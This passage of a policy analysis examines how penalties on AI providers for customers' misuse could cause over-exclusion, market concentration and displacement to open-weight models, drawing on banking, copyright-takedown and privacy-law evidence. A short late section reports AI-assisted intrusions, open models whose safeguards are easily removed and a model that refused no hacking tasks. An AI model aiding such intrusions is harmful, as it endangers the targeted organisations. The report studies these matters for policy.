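*UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), the FCA's review of case files, is better evidence of over-exclusion. It found that firms had refused customers because of general concerns about a group, or because of the cost of checking them. Charities struggled to answer banks' requests for information. Some firms recorded the reason for many decisions only as "other", so the FCA couldn't measure the harm precisely.

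Researchers disagree about how much of this the penalties caused. In *Debanked*, a paper from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, Whyte blames money-laundering rules with penalties that can reach billions of pounds. In *Heat versus Light*, Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) agree that banks have cut off whole regions and sectors, but find significant reason to doubt that enforcement was the cause. They point to other possible causes, such as capital requirements and competition from financial technology companies. A bank that drops an unprofitable customer may also prefer to blame its regulator. But low profit and fear of penalties can work together, since even a small expected penalty can outweigh the thin margin a bank earns on a customer, and surveys can't easily separate the two.

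### Copyright complaints

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, lets an online service avoid liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material after a copyright complaint. A single lawful page is worth very little to the service, so it has little reason to question a complaint.

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most sent to Google's search engine. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In one case in 25, the material didn't match the work the sender said it infringed. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time. Google therefore probably granted most of the doubtful ones.

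The 30% includes requests that merely described the work or its location poorly, so it is not an error rate. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consisted mainly of complaints to Google, which helped fund the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed the funding and said Google had no influence on the results. The one-in-25 mismatch rate is harder to dispute, but it too may not apply to smaller services.

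A survey of such research by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes a more direct test from 2004. A Dutch group posted an out-of-copyright 19th-century essay through ten internet companies and then sent them false complaints about it. Seven of them removed it. The test did not measure how often companies receive false complaints. In an Israeli study in the same survey, at least 88% of genuine copyright requests concerned clear infringement and only 5% concerned uses that were probably lawful. According to the survey, many of the researchers had a particular interest in free expression, and there is little data on unlawful material that companies failed to remove.

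Losing one web page is also much less serious than losing a supplier. When an AI provider closes an account, it gives up the customer's future fees, so it should be less willing than a search engine to act on a weak complaint.

### The 2018 law on sex trafficking

FOSTA, a US law enacted in April 2018, reduced websites' immunity for content connected with sex trafficking. People who run a website intending to promote prostitution can face up to 25 years in prison if they promote the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contribute to trafficking.

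Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* reports that many companies responded by closing or limiting services, including some that had little or nothing to do with trafficking. Yet GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision by March 2021, and that courts had awarded no damages. The threat of a severe penalty was apparently enough to make companies cut services, even though prosecutors hardly used it. Under the refusal rule, a very large penalty can outweigh a customer's fees even when the chance of paying it is tiny.

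The law's benefits are uncertain. GAO found that websites selling sex had moved abroad and that police had more difficulty gathering evidence. But the authorities had seized Backpage, the largest such site, five days before the law took effect. OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* notes that nobody can attribute the market's changes to one event or the other. The seizure is a less convincing explanation for the closure of unrelated services. Brookings doesn't estimate how many lawful users lost access, so that number is unknown.

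### Who loses access to AI models

The refusal rule suggests that AI providers would turn away customers who bring in little money, are hard to check or could cause a very large penalty. There is much less evidence on whether they already do so.

| Group | Why a provider might refuse | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms | Ownership is harder to check, and export penalties are high | Documented: the June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone |
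| Security researchers | Their requests can look like an attacker's | Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations; wrongful refusals of researchers are conjecture |
| Start-ups without a record | They spend little and can't yet show that they are safe | Conjecture |
| Lawful but disreputable trades | Bad publicity adds to the cost of a violation | Conjecture for AI, though payment companies' pressure led Steam and itch.io to restrict lawful games |

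Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that in October 2026 some users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, said the company had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. These seem to have been individual users, so the reports are only indirect evidence about deployers. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* mentions reports of whole companies losing access, but it is a weak source.

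Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, up from 3%. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Because Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason or type of customer, the figures don't show whether start-ups or foreign firms fared worse than others.

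### When exclusion is the purpose

Supporters of upstream penalties can reply that the law is supposed to exclude some customers. The debt firm should not have had access. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). If a violation could cause $1 billion of harm, society should refuse a customer worth $5,000 if the chance of a violation is above one in 200,000. Hardly any unknown customer could show that its risk was lower than that, so it is reasonable to limit the most dangerous abilities to customers the provider has investigated.

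The number of refusals is therefore weak evidence of whether a policy is too strict. Judging that requires knowing how many of the refused customers society would have allowed, and none of the bank, copyright or AI figures measures this.

But even when a provider is right to refuse a customer, that customer is usually honest. Society gains by refusing all customers with a risk of 8%, although 92 in every 100 would have done nothing wrong. Those 92 lose access to protect everyone else, which is a good reason to give them a chance to show that they are safer than they look.

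### Reasons, appeals, limits and a duty to serve

Giving reasons for a refusal is the cheapest remedy. A charity that knows its application failed because the provider couldn't identify its trustees can send their names. But a fraudster also learns what to fake. A provider could reduce this problem by saying what evidence it needs without revealing how it detected the risk. Having to give a reason would also discourage vague records like those the FCA found at banks.

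Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they do little to change the provider's incentives. In the example, the provider is $1,500 better off refusing a customer with a 2% risk. About 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned in early 2026 appealed. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, the provider would have to pay about $43,000 per appeal before refusing became unprofitable.

Who decides the appeal also matters. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company's own safeguards team reviews bans. British bank customers, including small businesses and charities, can go to an independent ombudsman, who can order a bank to reopen an account. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a similar idea for online content in an experiment described in the Stanford survey. Users paid a deposit to challenge a removal before an outside body and got it back at the platform's expense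 if they won. More users took part, and the number of correct decisions rose significantly. A similar scheme for AI customers would also need to protect the provider from strict liability for any customer it had to readmit. Otherwise, the provider would fight every appeal.

Graded limits look more promising because they can make a risky customer worth serving, provided they reduce the possible harm by a larger percentage than the provider's margin. If a provider cuts the charity's usage by 90%, and both the margin and the harm fall by 90%, it will still refuse the charity when the risk is above 0.5%. If it instead lets the charity's chatbot answer questions but blocks it from sending bulk messages to strangers, the possible harm might fall to $10,000 and the margin only to $400. The provider would then accept a risk of up to 4%. A cap on usage can still help if a customer's first few months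 reveal whether it is honest. Limits of this kind don't help when a single answer could cause a disaster.

YouTube's automated copyright system often uses a milder measure than removal. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reported that in more than 90% of that year's 2.2 billion claims, the copyright owner took the advertising revenue and left the video up. Users disputed fewer than 1% of claims but won over 65% of those disputes. Temporary suspension is also milder than termination, though the FCA warns that it can still cause significant harm. For example, a clinic whose appointment service stops for a month may lose its patients.

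A duty to serve is the strongest option. Britain's nine largest account providers must offer a basic account, without an overdraft, to eligible individuals who can't get another one, but businesses have no such right. France gives residents a right to an account, and Belgium extends the right to businesses. An AI provider could similarly have to offer a less capable model to any business that passed an identity check. This would help start-ups and unpopular trades, but not researchers who need the most capable models. The law would have to exempt the provider from strict liability for customers it had to accept. Otherwise the provider would lose $1,500 on each customer with a 2% risk, and would have an incentive to make the identity check hard to pass.

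## Market power: who can afford to be a gatekeeper

Upstream penalties could also change who supplies AI models. Monitoring may cost more than a small provider can afford. A provider that sells its own applications may use a duty to police its customers as an excuse to drop those that compete with it. Some customers may also switch to open-weight models, where nobody monitors them. That would partly offset the first two effects, because the large hosted providers would lose business.

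### The cost of monitoring for a small provider

Some monitoring costs are the same for providers of any size. Suppose a supervision rule requires detection software, lawyers and a round-the-clock review team, which together cost $20 million a year. Checking customers and investigating alerts costs another 0.5% of revenue.

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
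| Fixed cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost that grows with revenue | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 0.6% | 20.5% |

If both made a 15% profit before the rule, the large provider still makes 14.4%, while the small one loses 5.5%. The small one can't simply raise its prices, because its customers would move to its rival. It would need revenue of about $138 million to break even.

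The gap shrinks if small providers can share the fixed cost. Card acquirers already hire outside companies to monitor their merchants. If a similar company monitored deployers for 2% of a provider's revenue, the small provider would pay it $2 million. But another company would then read the deployers' messages.

The cost to a small provider also depends on the type of liability. If the authorities trace ten frauds a year to the small provider and charge it $100,000 for each, strict liability costs it $1 million, and it has no reason to build a $20 million programme. A rule that requires the programme costs it about 20 times as much. So a supervision rule can be harder on a small provider than strict liability, even though it is fairer to a careful one. But strict liability is weaker if the small provider is itself judgment-proof, as it may be.

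### Evidence from the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence of how regulation affects companies of different sizes. Websites often rely on outside vendors for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, cites a study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, who found that websites cut their use of vendors and that concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The main beneficiaries were companies such as Facebook and Google.

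Small websites also lost traffic. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covered 6,387 websites and estimated that the law reduced weekly visits by 4.9% after three months and 10% after 18 months. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites and those that people visit for pleasure, although nearly a quarter of the sites gained visitors.

The average cost to businesses was modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites estimates that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%, and that companies stored 26% less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. It treats the uneven burden on small firms as the more robust finding.

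*Before and after GDPR* (2021), however, found no large change in which companies tracked app users in the UK Google Play store. It suggested that small, specialised trackers could sometimes offer app makers a better deal than the market leaders.

Only some of this applies to AI. Under the GDPR, a website takes a legal risk when it chooses a vendor, so it has a reason to prefer a well-known one. An upstream penalty instead makes the supplier liable for its customers' conduct. A deployer might still prefer a large provider for fear that a small one would lose its licence, but that seems a weaker reason.

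Training costs had also concentrated the supply of the best models before anyone proposed such penalties. A developer that spends billions of dollars on training can easily absorb another $20 million. The rule would threaten smaller companies that host open models or adapt models for one language or industry more. The GDPR studies make it plausible that a uniform monitoring duty would push some of them out of the market, but they can't show how many.

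### Providers that compete with their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding assistants, and so do some businesses that pay for access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for one of those businesses, Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of short notice and said the company had wanted to pay for its full capacity.

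Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported takeover of the company. He said selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The takeover fell through the following month.

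OpenAI gave a different sort of reason in August 2026, when it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reported that OpenAI pointed to alleged contract violations by other Musk companies.

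OpenAI also had commercial and personal reasons to stop supplying Cursor. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial earlier in 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor, Escalating Feud*). An outsider can't easily tell how much each reason counted.

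Anthropic kept supplying Cursor even though a competitor now owned it. The research firm IDC (2026) suggested that Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power could explain why it treated Cursor better than Windsurf.

The cases show that providers are willing to drop rivals, but they don't show that penalties would make this more common, because no law required either provider to police its customers. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, and Anthropic did not disguise its reason. A duty to police customers would be more useful as an excuse where a contract, a competition authority or a duty to serve limited that freedom. It could also justify cutting a rival off quickly. OpenAI gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare, but a provider that suspects a violation can suspend an account immediately.

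Monitoring could give a provider another advantage, because to look for violations it may have to read the instructions a rival wrote for its product and the questions the rival's customers ask. A law could require the provider to keep this material from its product teams. Systems like the one OpenAI announced, which alert a provider to suspected misuse without showing it the messages, would protect rivals better.

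### Van Loo's warning

The power to cut off a business is also central to Van Loo's argument in *The New Gatekeepers* that badly designed policing duties create unaccountable private authority. A company can replace an auditor that refuses to approve its reports, so auditors are reluctant to refuse. A large company that polices its business partners has no such worry, and losing its business can devastate them. Yet courts are unlikely to overturn these arrangements, and the public has less say in them than in an agency's regulations.

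Van Loo also sees advantages in using the largest companies as enforcers. Regulators already watch these companies, so overseeing them is easier than overseeing a new class of auditors. Companies that sell to the public may also respond to public concerns more readily than auditors do. Van Loo considers the practice too new and too little studied for a firm verdict.

The warning applies more strongly to AI when deployers can't easily switch providers. Cursor had another model ready, but a small clinic whose software works with only one provider's model is in a much weaker position. A regulator that relies on providers to police deployers may also come to prefer a market with only a few providers, because fewer are easier to supervise.

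### Shared blacklists

Switching providers would become much harder if providers shared a list of banned customers, as card acquirers do with MATCH. Such a list would be useful because a fraudster banned by one provider can otherwise go to the next.

Suppose five providers each independently catch 40% of fraudsters and wrongly ban 2% of honest customers. Without a shared ban list, a fraudster who tries all five has only a 1% chance of losing access everywhere, and an honest customer has almost none. With a list, a ban by the first provider also applies at the other four, so 40% of fraudsters and 2% of honest customers lose access everywhere. If one customer in 100 is a fraudster, the list shuts out 4 fraudsters and about 20 honest customers for every 1,000 customers.

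That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the fraudsters do enough damage. In practice, the providers' mistakes would overlap, because a business that looks suspicious to one will often look suspicious to the others. Some honest businesses would therefore struggle to find a provider even without a list, so the list would do less additional harm than the example suggests.

A list would be most dangerous if a provider could add its own competitors to it. Unlike MATCH, an AI version should let an independent body remove entries, and should require that body's approval before a provider lists a competitor.

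### Customers who leave for open weights

Customers refused by every hosted provider can still download a model. How much they lose by doing so depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index of ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, measures the gap in hacking ability, as does the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap for general ability.

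| Source | Ability measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

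AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, released it on November 4.

Controls on the best hosted models might therefore delay a hacker by a few months, giving software companies time to fix flaws. They would hardly delay the debt firm, because its messages didn't require the best model of this year or last.

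Honest businesses are already moving to open models to save money. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a software executive said that use of open weights had surged because the leading models were "too expensive", and Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Compared with savings that large, a 1% or 2% price rise to pay for monitoring would probably change few decisions. Refusals and intrusive checks are more likely to drive customers away, including fraudsters but also hospitals that don't want anyone reading their patients' messages.

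### What attackers used in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

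Johnson also reported a talk in which Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and told an AI model to find a way in, without explaining how. It took the model 90 minutes. Loui said the safeguards on older open models, such as DeepSeek's, were easy to overcome.

This supports the worry about open weights, but it doesn't prove that monitoring drove the attackers there, since they may have just wanted something cheap. The quoted statement also doesn't show how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access. This matters because a penalty could give providers a reason to find and close the resellers' accounts.

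The NCSC thought that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker only capabilities available elsewhere. For attacks like these, money spent on fixing old software may prevent more harm than money spent on monitoring model customers.

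Displacement weakens the case for a penalty but does not necessarily eliminate it. In the worked example based on Hua and Spier's model, a penalty of 18 led the provider to block 40 harmful deployers, which benefited society by 320 and cost 160 in monitoring. If half of those deployers switched to an open model and did the same harm, the benefit would fall to 160, which would only cover the cost of monitoring. The best penalty would then be 14. The provider would block 20 deployers, 10 of whom would carry on elsewhere, for a benefit of 80 and a monitoring cost of 40. If every blocked deployer could switch, the best penalty would be zero.

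### Small deployers and exemptions for small providers

Leaving providers free of penalties can also favour large companies. The debt charity could have to pay, under the indemnities in some standard contracts, for a hidden fault that only the provider could have found. Competition may not correct this, because the charity's clients didn't choose the model provider. Making providers liable for such faults could help small deployers while burdening small providers. This argument doesn't apply to the debt firm, which deliberately caused its clients' losses.

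Legislators could spare small providers the heaviest duties by setting a size threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this approach for data protection and praises an Indian law that reserves its strictest duties for the largest data processors. The paper also warns that the government, which chooses those companies, might use that power for other purposes.

If small providers were exempt, fraudsters would look for them, and a company just below the cutoff would have a reason to stop growing. If the cutoff were $100 million in revenue, growing from $99 million to $101 million would cost the small provider in the earlier example more than $20 million a year.

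Scaling duties to a provider's size would avoid most of this. The rules could require every provider to record who its customers are and answer complaints, but require only large ones to run automated monitoring. If the basic duties cost $200,000 a year, they would take 0.2% of the small provider's revenue. They would also have been the most useful duties in the debt firm's case, where a victim's complaint was better evidence than the messages.

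For severe harms, a threshold based on what the model can do makes more sense than one based on revenue. A small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's if it is exceptionally good at hacking. But the threshold would need frequent revision, because at the lag Lee and Barry measured, a hacking ability found only in the best hosted model in June would be available in a downloadable model by about January.

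### Whether the law could cover open weights

A publisher of open weights can't supervise the people who download them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it received. Even if Z.ai released a more cautious version, it couldn't recall the copies people already had.

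A penalty could therefore influence only what the publisher does before release, such as testing the model, making its safeguards harder to remove, or deciding not to release it. Legislators could require the testing without waiting for a customer to commit a crime. They could also forbid the release of certain models, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September Washington had considered a ban on open weights and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it welcomed that decision.

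Enforcement would also be uneven, because American authorities can fine Amazon but would have trouble collecting from Moonshot or Z.ai. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo in December. If a penalty persuaded Amazon to withdraw Ergo, criminals could still use the better Chinese model, while businesses that preferred an American supplier would have less choice.

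Companies that host open models for others are a more promising target. Many deployers don't own suitable computers and rent access from these hosts, which can keep records and close accounts much as a developer that hosts its own model can. A law could put the same duties on whoever operates the model, whether or not they trained it. Many hosts are small, so the fixed costs would be a serious problem for them unless smaller hosts had lighter duties. Deployers could also switch to a host in a country without such a law.

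No supplier could monitor deployers that run a model on their own machines. These deployers might have to accept a weaker model, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less.
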